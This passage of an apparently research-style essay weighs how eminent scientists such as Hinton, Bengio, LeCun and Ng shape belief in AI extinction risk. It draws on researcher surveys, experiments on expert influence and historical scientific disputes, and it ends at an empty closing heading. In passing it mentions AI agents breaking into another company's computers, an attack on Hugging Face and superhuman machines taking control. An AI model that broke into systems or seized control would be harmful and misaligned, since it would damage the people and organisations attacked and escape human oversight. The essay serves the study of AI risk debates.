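On the basic question about extinction, researchers' mean estimate was 15.7 percent in 2022 and 16.2 percent in 2023, and the median stayed at 5 percent. The share who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but researchers from the original two answered much like the rest. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and one might have expected that alone to raise the estimates.

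Support for safety research didn't rise much after Hinton and Bengio changed their views, either. The share of researchers who wanted society to give it more priority was 49 percent in 2016, 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Perhaps the five months between their change and the 2023 survey were too short for them to have an effect, or perhaps they influenced officials and funders but not colleagues who already had opinions. But the figures are evidence against the idea that two eminent converts changed the field's opinion.

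The survey results fit somewhat better with the prediction that safety research would gain acceptance while the extinction claim stayed contested. How much better depends on what probability counts as taking extinction seriously. In 2023, 70 percent of surveyed researchers wanted more priority for safety research and 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, which isn't a large gap. With a threshold of 10 percent, the second figure drops to 38 percent and the gap widens to 32 points. The survey also defined safety research broadly enough to include work that LeCun or Ng might support, such as making AI systems easier to understand.

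A later survey would show whether the warnings from eminent insiders affected researchers' opinions after a delay. AI Impacts ran one in 2024, but in June 2026 it still described the results as "coming soon". O'Donovan's survey closed in July 2024. Both large surveys therefore describe the opinions of researchers who had not yet seen AI agents break into another company's computers, or solve a problem that researchers had expected to remain unsolved until about 2050.

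## Experiments on how eminence affects belief in an idea

The surveys can't show whether Hinton and Bengio changed anyone's mind, because ChatGPT came out at about the same time as their warnings. An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping an idea the same and varying who supports it, or how many experts oppose it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the extinction warnings, with Hinton's name on one version and LeCun's on another. But researchers have done similar work on internet standards, economics and climate change, and have tested messages about AI without varying the messenger.

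### Names that went missing

The cleanest evidence comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a largely volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards and announces new proposals by email. For a time, when submissions were unusually heavy, the emails replaced some authors' names with "et al." This was a natural experiment, because names were hidden due to the volume of submissions rather than anything in the proposals. *Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011) compared the effect of hiding well-known names with that of hiding obscure ones.

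Proposals by well-known authors were normally more likely to end in publication. Simcoe and Waguespack estimated that the visible names could explain up to three quarters of the gap. As a hypothetical example, if 20 percent of proposals by well-known authors succeeded and 8 percent of the others did, the names could account for up to nine of the 12 percentage points.

The effect disappeared for proposals that had passed an earlier screening and got closer scrutiny. Drafts by well-known authors also drew more discussion online, so the names probably helped largely by getting people to read them. Hinton's name may likewise have drawn readers in 2023 to an argument that had been available for years, and LeCun's name draws readers to his dismissals. Scrutiny may do less to cancel the effect of famous names in the AI dispute, because engineers can check whether a protocol works but no reviewer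 can check whether a superhuman machine would take over.

### After an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance less because its opponents change their minds than because they eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

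After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, but the number of papers by outsiders who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6 percent. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The increase implies that the star's presence had kept outsiders' output about 8 percent below what it would otherwise have been.

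Outsiders seem to have stayed out of these fields because they didn't want to challenge the leader. Few of the 452 eminent scientists were journal editors or members of grant committees when they died, so most of them can't have kept many rivals out by rejecting their papers and grant applications. Outsiders also entered less often where the dead scientist's close collaborators controlled journals or funding.

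This supports the idea that eminent opponents mainly deter people who haven't yet committed. It may also help explain why the early AI safety movement wrote for its own forums rather than for machine learning conferences. But the deterrent effect was modest even in fields with an undisputed star. It should be smaller still in a field whose stars disagree, because a young researcher who expects LeCun's contempt can work with Bengio instead.

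A serious weakness of the comparison is that Azoulay and his coauthors didn't select for scientists who opposed a particular idea, or for subfields where two equally famous people disagreed. A star's death also removes a competitor for grants and a source of good ideas, and some newcomers may simply have filled the gap.

### Ideas that spread

Natural experiments like deaths and missing names are rare, so most work on how ideas spread has to use correlations. In the largest such study, *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) searched the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles for terms that first appeared between 1993 and 2016. They found 56,540 terms, including "CRISPR" and "water footprint", and followed each one through later articles.

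The researchers based their hypotheses partly on Frickel and Gross. They expected an idea to spread further if prominent authors adopted it, if the same people kept championing it, and if it was linked to concepts that were already important. They concluded that the status and resources of an idea's authors matter, but only in combination with how well the idea fits existing research. New ideas did best when they reached large networks of otherwise unconnected authors, who used them consistently and alongside other prominent ideas. These conditions mattered more later on than when an idea was first introduced.

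If this holds for AI safety, a few famous converts matter less than adoption by many research groups that don't know each other. A movement that recruits heavily from effective altruism, where people tend to know each other, would have trouble getting that kind of adoption. Describing the danger as a defect in reinforcement learning, as Bengio does, also helps because thousands of researchers already work on it.

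The study can't show that prominent authors cause an idea to spread, since they may be good at picking ideas that would have spread anyway. Cheng and colleagues measured prominence by an author's position in collaboration networks, not by prizes. They counted uses of a term whatever the author thought of it, so a paper that ridiculed "existential risk" in its abstract would count toward the idea's spread as much as one that defended it. The results are therefore better evidence about what makes an idea normal to discuss than about what makes scientists believe it.

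### When the public sees experts disagree

Most voters and officials don't read the research but see experts in the news, often one from each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants how many economists on a panel took each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They were worse than the other participants at distinguishing questions on which economists largely agreed from questions on which economists were split, though both groups saw the same numbers.

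A news report that quotes Hinton and then LeCun could easily do the same. Readers might think the founders of deep learning are evenly divided, even if the report also said that two of the three 2018 Turing Award winners warn of the danger and only LeCun dismisses it.

Skeptics may sway the public even when they are visibly outnumbered. In a survey experiment on about 1,000 Americans, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014, *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*) varied how many scientists were said to dissent. Even a fairly small dissenting minority reduced support for environmental regulation. If people treat AI the same way, one skeptic of LeCun's stature could offset several people of Hinton's stature who warn of extinction, which would support the prediction of a lasting stalemate.

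*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, with more than 10,000 people, that makes this less certain. Hearing that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate raised participants' estimates of the consensus considerably, but it raised their own belief and worry only slightly and didn't directly increase their support for public action. So opinions about policy may not depend much on what people think experts believe. If so, a divided field would do less damage to the case for AI regulation than the American experiment suggests, and the warners would gain little with the public by winning over the rest of their colleagues.

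People's values also affect whom they consider an expert. In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed about 1,500 Americans a fictional scientist with excellent credentials. Some participants read that he considered climate change a grave danger, while others read that he thought the evidence was too weak to say. His credentials were identical, but participants were much more likely to call him a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert when his conclusion suited their political and cultural values. An AI dispute with prizewinners on both sides makes this easy, because people can pick the prizewinner they like without rejecting expertise as such.

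### What messages about AI do

Experiments on AI have mostly varied the danger people read about, without varying who warns of it. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes three online experiments by political scientists at the University of Zurich, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its benefits or about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry throughout.

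This is good evidence against one version of Margaret Mitchell's complaint about Hinton. Ordinary people can apparently worry about discrimination and extinction at the same time. The experiments don't show whether funders and legislators, who have limited money and time, can do the same.

Warnings seem to have less effect on what people want governments to do. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports a study in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people different forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Those who read the earlier dates were slightly more worried, but their opinions on government safety nets didn't change significantly. The climate experiment showed much the same pattern.

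### The British study that Ng cited

Ng has cited an experiment of this kind as evidence that the extinction argument failed with the public. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he credited it only to "a UK group". By his account, messages about extinction largely failed, messages about warfare and the environment worked better, and messages about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act.

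The best match is a randomized trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

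If this is the study Ng meant, he was right that the extinction message did badly. But the trial measured willingness to act, not belief. Someone might think AI could well kill everyone and still see no point in signing a petition about it, whereas residents can stop a data center down the road. The index also seems to score the harms relative to one another, since the top one scores exactly 100. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that only 14 percent of people were persuaded, or that the message had no effect.

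The trial can't support Ng's claim that his community had "beat it back." It compared messages at a single time, so it can't show that the extinction message had ever worked better.

His remark about children is harder to trace. According to the forum post, the trial didn't cover children and AI companions, but anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during a scandal over the chatbot Grok, which people were using to make fake nude images. Ng may have had those answers in mind, or he may have combined the trial with another study. A few months earlier, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

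The purpose of this research gave Ng some reason to suspect campaigners. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab asked for money to find messages that AI safety campaigners could use at once. But campaigners of every kind test messages, and the lab did so openly. It also included a harm that it might have preferred to see do well in the tests.

The proposal called for eight groups of participants, which would mean about 430 people in each if the lab kept to that number. If a quarter of a typical group signed a petition, two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A gap as wide as the one between 100 and 14 on the index may well be real, but harms with similar scores could easily change order in another sample.

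### Why extinction does badly as a message

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. Reminders of death make people defensive. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. And people find it hard to care about a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives. They consider a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which raised alarm about nuclear war. They answer that by then nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and millions of people remembered the bombing of many others.

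If the explanation from experience is right, extinction should become a better message once something alarming has happened. There is a faint sign of this in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes American focus groups in July and August, soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Conservatives and liberals of both sexes responded well to a case for safety guardrails that began with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved to the attack and finally to catastrophe. But the focus groups had no random assignment, so it isn't clear how much the attack contributed to the response and how much the order of the story did.

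The March trial may therefore be out of date. In a later poll for LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four Britons said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. People are often wrong about why they changed their behavior, but that is a surprisingly large share for a message that had come last a few months before.

### An evening at Harvard

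An event at Harvard on March 11, 2026, tested the full extinction argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human text. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

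Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median estimate of AI existential risk rose from 50 to 70 percent among the 89 people who completed both surveys. The rise in the median exaggerates the change, because attendees chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by just one. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

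| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less about the argument changed their views more. This makes sense if most of those who knew more had already taken the argument into account. The apparent reversal among experts comes from only two people changing their answers.

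The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent of them already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, so they were very different from the general public. The study had no control group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second, the true change was smaller than the measured one. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper themselves, and they acknowledge most of these problems.

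They also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares two explanations of the 35 changed answers. The observed result, 29 up and six down, is 3,734 times more likely if each change had a 29 in 35 chance of going up than if up and down were equally likely. The ratio is strong evidence that estimates rose during the evening, but readers could mistake it for evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

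### Likelihood ratios and gatekeepers

The Harvard figures allow a rough check on the invented likelihood ratio of 3 for each eminent warning. A rise from 50.5 to 56.9 percent multiplies the odds by about 1.3. Among people who had heard only a little about the argument, a rise of 12 points from about 50 percent multiplies the odds by about 1.6. An hour of argument therefore had less effect on a sympathetic audience than the earlier example assumed for a single warning. But Soares has not won a Turing Award, and the evening tested his arguments together with his reputation.

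A ratio measured this way describes how far people move, and the internet standards study offers slightly more evidence about how far they should. In that study, names stopped mattering when people examined proposals carefully, as one would expect if a name mainly substitutes for knowing what a proposal contains. By the same logic, an official who has worked through the argument for extinction risk should give less weight to Hinton's support than one who knows only that Hinton won a Nobel Prize. The same applies to LeCun's opposition.

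The study of deaths suggests a weaker effect on gatekeepers than the earlier example, in which skeptics cut each gatekeeper's chance of favoring a project from 50 to 30 percent. If an eminent opponent instead reduces that chance by 8 percent of its value, it falls from 50 to 46 percent. A research project that needs one approval out of four then passes about 91 percent of the time instead of 94, while legislation that needs all four passes about 4.5 percent of the time instead of 6, a drop of more than a quarter. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because they treat a fall in the number of papers as if it were a fall in approvals.

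The same study counts against the assumption that gatekeepers decide independently, because a star's collaborators could keep outsiders away even after the star died. American life scientists also depend heavily on one funder, the National Institutes of Health. Private donors and, more recently, AI companies have paid for AI safety work, and neither needs an eminent skeptic's approval. Skeptics in machine learning may therefore have less power over research than the stars in the study had.

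Researchers could test the effect of eminence directly and cheaply by randomly assigning people to read Hinton's warning, LeCun's dismissal, both or neither, with the names and prizes removed from half the copies. Comparing the named and anonymous versions would isolate the effect, and the results from people who read both would show whether it cancels out when two eminent people disagree. The closest evidence so far comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who observed that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the 2023 statement that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed. This is weak evidence, because people can change their minds without searching for the topic.

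Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only how much eminent people influence what others believe. Judging how much influence they should have would require knowing how often eminent scientists have been right when they warned of a danger that equally eminent scientists dismissed.

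## Earlier disputes with eminent scientists on both sides

Nobody has a complete list of the dangers that eminent scientists have warned about, so we can't tell from history how often such warnings come true. People mostly remember the ones that were right or that started a famous quarrel. Individual cases can still show how eminent opponents use their standing and what happens to the field. The six cases below differ in how eminent the scientists on each side were. Because the cases are illustrations rather than a sample, the reasons for each outcome matter more than a count of outcomes.

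### Genetic toxicology, a movement of insiders

Genetic toxicology studies how chemicals and other agents damage genes. It makes a good baseline because established geneticists built it and met more indifference than opposition. *Chemical Consequences* (Frickel, 2004) describes how they did it. In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson discovered that mustard gas causes mutations, and over the next two decades geneticists used such chemicals as laboratory tools. In the late 1960s a small group of them began to worry about chemicals in food, cosmetics and medicines. If these chemicals damaged people's sperm and egg cells, later generations would inherit the damage, a threat that one scientist called a "genetic emergency".

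Alexander Hollaender helped found the Environmental Mutagen Society in early 1969. He had founded the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and knew Washington's scientific elite. The society had 87 members that June and 452 a year later. By 1976 scientists had founded eight more such societies and four journals, and Congress had passed a law whose requirements for new chemicals included mutation tests.

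This is what the insider proposition predicts, but it isn't an independent test, because Frickel studied the case before he and Gross published their theory. Eminent scientists were also concerned long before the movement began. In *Some Early Stirrings (1950 ff.) of Concern About Environmental Mutagens*, Lederberg (1997) published letters that he and Hermann Muller had exchanged in 1950. Muller already had a Nobel Prize and Lederberg would soon win one, yet no movement formed for another 19 years. Frickel attributes its rise to deliberate organizing by scientists. Funding cuts probably helped too. Federal support for basic research fell by 10 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1971, which gave Oak Ridge's biologists a reason to look for work with more practical benefits.

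The field began with a fear of inherited mutations, but by the mid-1970s its emphasis had moved to cancer. *Heritable hazards of smoking* attributes the change to the difficulty and expense of tests on sperm and egg cells, and to the invention of the Ames test, which uses bacteria. Allen (2005), in a review also titled *Chemical consequences*, notes that genetic tests had become standard in drug approval, while testimony about the human gene pool had gradually become less frequent.

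As of 2020, according to *Heritable hazards of smoking*, no national or international agency had declared that any agent causes inherited mutations in people, which would make it a human germ-cell mutagen, though the evidence pointed to tobacco smoke. Regulators now classify some chemicals as likely to cause such mutations. *Risk Assessment of Impairment of Fertility Due to Exposure to Tobacco Constituents* lists acrylamide and ethylene oxide among them. That classification rests mainly on animal tests, so the original fear remains plausible but unproven in humans.

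Researchers left the field's founding concern for a question they could answer more easily; no eminent skeptic drove them away from it. The same could happen in AI safety even if LeCun and Ng had never commented on it, because it is much easier to test whether a chatbot gives out instructions for making a weapon than whether a superhuman machine would take control.

### Sociobiology at Harvard

The AI dispute has more in common with a quarrel that began at Harvard in 1975. That year Edward O. Wilson, a zoologist best known for his work on ants, published *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis*, on the biological basis of all social behavior. Most of the book was about animals, but in the last chapter Wilson suggested that genes might partly explain human aggression, sex roles, morality and religion.

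Wilson was building on respected work by William Hamilton, Robert Trivers and John Maynard Smith, who had recently explained how evolution could favor animals that make sacrifices for their relatives (Segerstråle, 2000, *Politics by Scientific Means and Science by Political Means*). But two of his main opponents were also eminent Harvard biologists. Richard Lewontin was a leading population geneticist whose office was in the same building as Wilson's. Stephen Jay Gould was a paleontologist who became one of the best-known science writers in the world.

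Lewontin and Gould were among the 16 signers of *Against "Sociobiology"*, a letter to The New York Review of Books (Allen, Beckwith and colleagues, 1975). The signers argued that Wilson had no evidence for genes for conformity or spite, and that he passed off his own preferences as human nature. They also placed his book in a line of theories that had provided a basis for American sterilization laws and for the policies that led to the Nazi gas chambers. The signers included a premedical student and a high school teacher, but the Harvard professors attracted the attention. Daly (1975), in *The Second Wave Hits Wilson*, reported that Wilson then faced an hour of mostly hostile questions at a packed campus talk.

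In his reply, *For Sociobiology* (1975), Wilson called the accusation about Nazism "ugly, irresponsible, and totally false". He pointed out that he had publicly warned against concluding that whatever is natural is right. He had been friendly with some of the signers for years, and he complained that he learned of the letter only three days before it appeared. Three years later, activists at a scientific meeting in Washington poured a pitcher of ice water on him.

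Both sides did boundary-work, presenting their opponents' views as unscientific. Lewontin told the Harvard Gazette that because so little was known, research on the genetic control of human behavior was bound to produce "a pseudo-science that will inevitably be misused". Wilson (1976) described his critics as promoting a rigid belief system. LeCun's attacks on effective altruism resemble Wilson's reply, since both men attribute their opponents' scientific opinions to membership in a group with a creed.

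Segerstråle argues that the two sides also had different ideas of good science. Wilson's side thought it normal to build models with hypothetical genes and let laboratories look for the real ones later. Many critics came from experimental laboratories and thought nobody should talk about a gene that no one could identify. People who warn that AI could cause extinction also reason about something nobody has built yet, and Ng's complaint that they can't describe how extinction would happen is much like Lewontin's demand for real genes.

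The quarrel over sociobiology may have helped both sides. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists were too quick to assume that every trait is an adaptation. Gould later said that taking a strong position on it had opened up the debate to scientific criticism. The controversy also increased sales of Wilson's book. By 2000 Wilson was an international celebrity, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science had made Gould its president. So an eminent opponent can bring a movement attention as well as doubt. The interviews in which LeCun dismisses warnings of extinction probably also introduce some people to those warnings.

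Wilson told the Academy of Achievement that the animal part of his work had been "enormously successful" but that the human part had become politicized. Karen Strier, a primatologist quoted in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *E.O. Wilson, a Pioneer of Evolutionary Biology, Dies at 92*, also praised the book's effect on animal research, calling it "liberating". The people who took up the study of human behavior renamed it evolutionary psychology and tried to distance themselves from sociobiology, but they met many of the same critics. The argument about Wilson himself has continued since his death. The University of Illinois' *David Sepkoski examines whether racism influenced the ideas of a renowned scientist* (2022) describes an essay that uses newly discovered letters to examine the influence of racism on his career.

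This is close to the prediction that research will gain legitimacy while the central claim stays contested. The two parts were easy to separate, though, because hardly anyone had objected to the chapters on ants. Biologists had also been studying animals this way for years before Wilson named the field, so that part's success owes less to his eminence than it might seem.

### Who got to keep the word "nanotechnology"

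Eric Drexler had much less standing than Wilson. He was a young engineer without a professorship when he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and popularized the word "nanotechnology". He imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules in place one at a time. Assemblers could make people very rich, but ones that copied themselves might also escape and consume the living world, which became known as the "gray goo" scenario. Drexler's most eminent supporter was Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who wrote the book's foreword, but few leading chemists supported him.

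The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, became Drexler's main opponent. In a 2001 Scientific American article, Smalley gave two reasons why assemblers couldn't work. An assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and there wouldn't be room for them. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes position molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which greatly limits what they can make. Drexler said his machines wouldn't use enzymes either.

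Drexler and Smalley's last exchange, published in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, did not resolve their dispute. Smalley closed by describing schoolchildren's essays on nanotechnology, many of which expressed worry about self-replicating robots. He told Drexler that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children". LeCun and Ng have made the same complaint about AI and high school students, on similarly limited evidence.

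Drexler and Smalley were also competing over the meaning of the word "nanotechnology." Drexler had told a Senate subcommittee about molecular nanotechnology in 1992. Smalley asked Congress for a national program in 1999, and President Clinton announced one the following January. Soon afterward Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist, published a widely read warning about self-replicating machines, which gave scientists hoping for this money a strong reason to keep nanotechnology from being associated with gray goo. Smalley, but not Drexler, attended the ceremony in December 2003 at which President Bush signed a law authorizing $3.7 billion over four years. Most of the money went to chemistry, materials and electronics at very small scales. An early version of the bill had asked for a study of Drexler's kind of manufacturing, but Congress changed this to a study of molecular self-assembly,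 a more conventional subject.

Smalley hadn't shown that assemblers were impossible. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems might achieve, and recommended experiments. But by then "nanotechnology" had come to mean the kind of work Smalley's colleagues did. Drexler began using other names for his idea and later worked on AI at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

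None of the three predictions describes this outcome, in which nanotechnology gained legitimacy but the movement that had made the word famous did not. Something similar could happen to "AI safety" if institutions paid for work under that name while excluding anyone who worries about losing control of AI. The AI risk movement is better protected than Drexler's was because its eminent supporters come from the field they criticize. Before 2023, when it had few insiders, it looked much more like his.

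### Behavior genetics and the cost of being attacked

Behavior genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences in behavior, has lasted for decades but remains controversial. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested that genes might explain part of the gap in average IQ scores between black and white Americans. William Shockley promoted similar ideas, though his Nobel Prize was in physics, for his part in inventing the transistor. Lewontin and Gould were again among the opponents. Panofsky (2018), in *Rethinking scientific authority*, notes that both built careers as public intellectuals partly by engaging with behavior genetics.

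Panofsky gives two reasons why the field kept giving race researchers a platform, even though its members had diverse politics and were skeptical that genetic explanations of racial differences were scientific. First, the struggle over race and IQ in the 1970s broke up a fairly coherent field, so most scientists who studied the inheritance of behavior no longer had the inclination, networks or institutions to rein in the race researchers. Second, sheltering them made the field look strong. Panofsky argues that refusing to disown its most provocative members can help a fairly weak field build authority, because it shows that the field won't give in to outsiders.

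The field survived the opposition of eminent scientists, and most researchers now accept its general finding that genes influence many behavioral traits. The racial claim, the field's worst, never gained similar acceptance, but the opposition may have made it harder to get rid of.

AI safety could have the same problem. If critics call everyone in the movement a cultist, a researcher who thinks Yudkowsky is far too certain of disaster may keep quiet rather than help the critics. There isn't much sign of this so far. Aaronson, for one, has disagreed with Yudkowsky in public. The danger would be greater in a smaller and poorer field with fewer people willing to argue in public.

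### Physicists against climate scientists

In climate science, the eminent opponents mostly came from outside the specialty. Frickel mentioned their campaign in his interview with Muehlhauser, and the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe it in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The book's main figures include Frederick Seitz, a solid-state physicist who had been president of the National Academy of Sciences, and William Nierenberg, a nuclear physicist who had directed a major oceanographic institution. With the astrophysicist Robert Jastrow, they founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. By the end of the decade, the institute was arguing that the sun could explain global warming.

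These men did little original research on the climate. They used their standing to reach people who couldn't judge the research themselves, by briefing the White House and writing for newspapers. In a 1996 Wall Street Journal article, Seitz accused the scientists who wrote a major United Nations climate report of improperly changing a chapter after its review. The scientists replied that they had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the rules required. Two years later Seitz wrote a letter supporting a petition against the Kyoto climate treaty. The organizers sent out the letter with an article in the format of the National Academy's journal, and the Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

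The campaign had little effect on climate research, which kept its funding and reached a strong consensus that people are warming the planet. It did better in politics, though it is hard to know how much Seitz contributed. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or leave developing countries without similar obligations. Senators from coal and oil states already had reasons to oppose such a treaty, but scientific doubt gave them a more respectable one. Because a bill needs so many approvals, a little more reluctance can be enough to stop it.

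People who warn about AI sometimes compare the skeptics to climate deniers, which is unfair to LeCun, who has spent his career on neural networks and is at least as qualified as Hinton to say what they can do. It would be fairer to compare Seitz with a famous scientist from another field who gives confident opinions about AI, whether reassuring or alarming. Skeptics might prefer to compare Hinton and Bengio to Drexler, but Hinton and Bengio are not outsiders. Each side can find a historical case in which people like its opponents look foolish, so it is better not to rely on only one.

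### How surgeons broke up a coalition

These disputes show what opponents did but not how their standing influenced individuals. Kellogg (2012), in *Making the Cut*, studied that influence in a dispute over working hours, rather than a scientific theory, at two American teaching hospitals she calls Calhoun and Advent. New rules limited trainee surgeons to 80 hours a week, but first-year trainees, or interns, had been working about 120. To comply, interns had to hand over unfinished work to a night team, and the senior trainees, called chiefs, had to let them.

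The reformers at each hospital were the female chiefs, a few male chiefs and the interns. Their opponents were male chiefs who had succeeded under the old system, in which a good surgeon was a tough man who practically lived in the hospital and never handed his work to anyone. At first the opponents insulted and threatened interns who tried to hand over work. When the reformers began to act together, the opponents attacked the coalition through its male members:

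1. They linked the reform to a group with lower status. In surgery that group was women, so they described handing over work and helping each other as soft and feminine.
2. They applied the label to the reformers who had more status to lose. They mocked men who went home on time as weak, but they didn't bother to mock the women.
3. They offered those men a way back. A man who ignored the new rules could join the others at the gym or get extra chances to operate. One chief let an obedient intern remove a spleen, an operation normally reserved for third- or fourth-year trainees.

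Opponents used this tactic at both hospitals, but it worked only at Calhoun. At the start of the year, 13 of the 16 trainees Kellogg interviewed there favored the reform. By the end, only three, all female chiefs, consistently followed it. One male chief who had been a vocal reformer changed his vote for a teaching award so that, he said, "the women wouldn't win". Calhoun's trainees also falsified their time sheets, so the hospital appeared to comply. At Advent, the reformers stayed united. Work went wrong whenever the other chiefs refused to cooperate, and those chiefs eventually gave in. The number of trainees using the new practices there rose from 10 of 14 to all 14.

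Kellogg attributes the difference to how secure the men felt beforehand. By chance, three of Calhoun's eight chiefs that year were women, compared with one of seven at Advent, and the women at Calhoun behaved more like the high-status men. All seven male reformers at Calhoun worried about seeming feminine, but none of the six at Advent did. The evidence is thin because it comes from 30 trainees at two hospitals. Kellogg acknowledges that the opponents may have used the tactic more aggressively at Calhoun, which her interviews couldn't measure well.

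She expects the tactic only when a reform threatens the standards by which high-status people distinguish themselves and people already associate the reform with a lower-status group. Both conditions hold to some extent in AI. Researchers earn prestige mainly by making systems more capable, and many of those who warn about extinction want to slow that work down. Concern about extinction began among bloggers and philosophers, so people can easily attach words such as "doomer" and "cult" to it.

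LeCun's treatment of Dario Amodei looks like the first two steps. He calls effective altruism toxic and then ties Amodei to it. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, much as Calhoun's men protested that they weren't weak, though his denial may simply be true. Unlike those men, he hasn't given up the cause, since he still calls for slower development. A skeptic who wanted to take the third step would most obviously offer a respected place in ordinary reliability engineering to anyone who stopped talking about extinction.

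If Kellogg is right, such pressure will hardly affect Hinton or Bengio, whose status is about as secure as a scientist's can be. It should work best on people just below them, such as a young professor who wants tenure or a manager at an AI company who wants a promotion. One could test this by checking who signs a first warning letter but not the next, provided the second letter's demands are no stronger.

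### The cases against the three predictions

| Case | Eminent supporters | Eminent opponents | What became of the work | What became of the central claim | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic toxicology | Established geneticists | None prominent | Routine part of chemical and drug testing | Plausible but unproven in people | Support from one faction is enough, for the research |
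| Sociobiology | Wilson and other evolutionary biologists | Lewontin, Gould | Thrived in the study of animals | Still disputed for humans | Research gains legitimacy, claim stays contested |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Minsky, from another field | Smalley | Other research got the name and the money | Unsettled and mostly ignored | None |
| Behavior genetics | Jensen; Shockley, from another field | Lewontin, Gould | Survived but broke into pieces | General claim accepted, racial claim not | Research gains legitimacy, with a lasting stalemate over race |
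| Climate science | Leading climate scientists | Seitz and other physicists | Thrived | Accepted by specialists, but laws came slowly | Support from one faction is enough in science; stalemate in politics |
| Surgical reform | Some male chiefs | Other male chiefs | Formal rules at both hospitals | Practice changed at only one | Depends on whether the coalition holds |

The prediction that one eminent faction is enough fits the cases where opponents came from outside the specialty or hardly existed, but AI is not such a case. Sociobiology is the only scientific case here in which people of similar rank in closely related specialties fought over the central claim for decades. It mostly supports the prediction that research gains legitimacy while the claim stays contested. One case is weak evidence, especially since someone looking for a split among insiders would naturally choose it.

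The table also offers no simple rule about whom to believe. Seitz was wrong about the climate. Lewontin and Gould were right that Wilson had identified no genes to support his claims about people, but the approach they attacked proved very productive in the study of animals. Smalley may have been right about assemblers, though nobody has settled the matter. In each case, the quality of a scientist's argument was a better guide than the scientist's prizes.

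### What differs for AI

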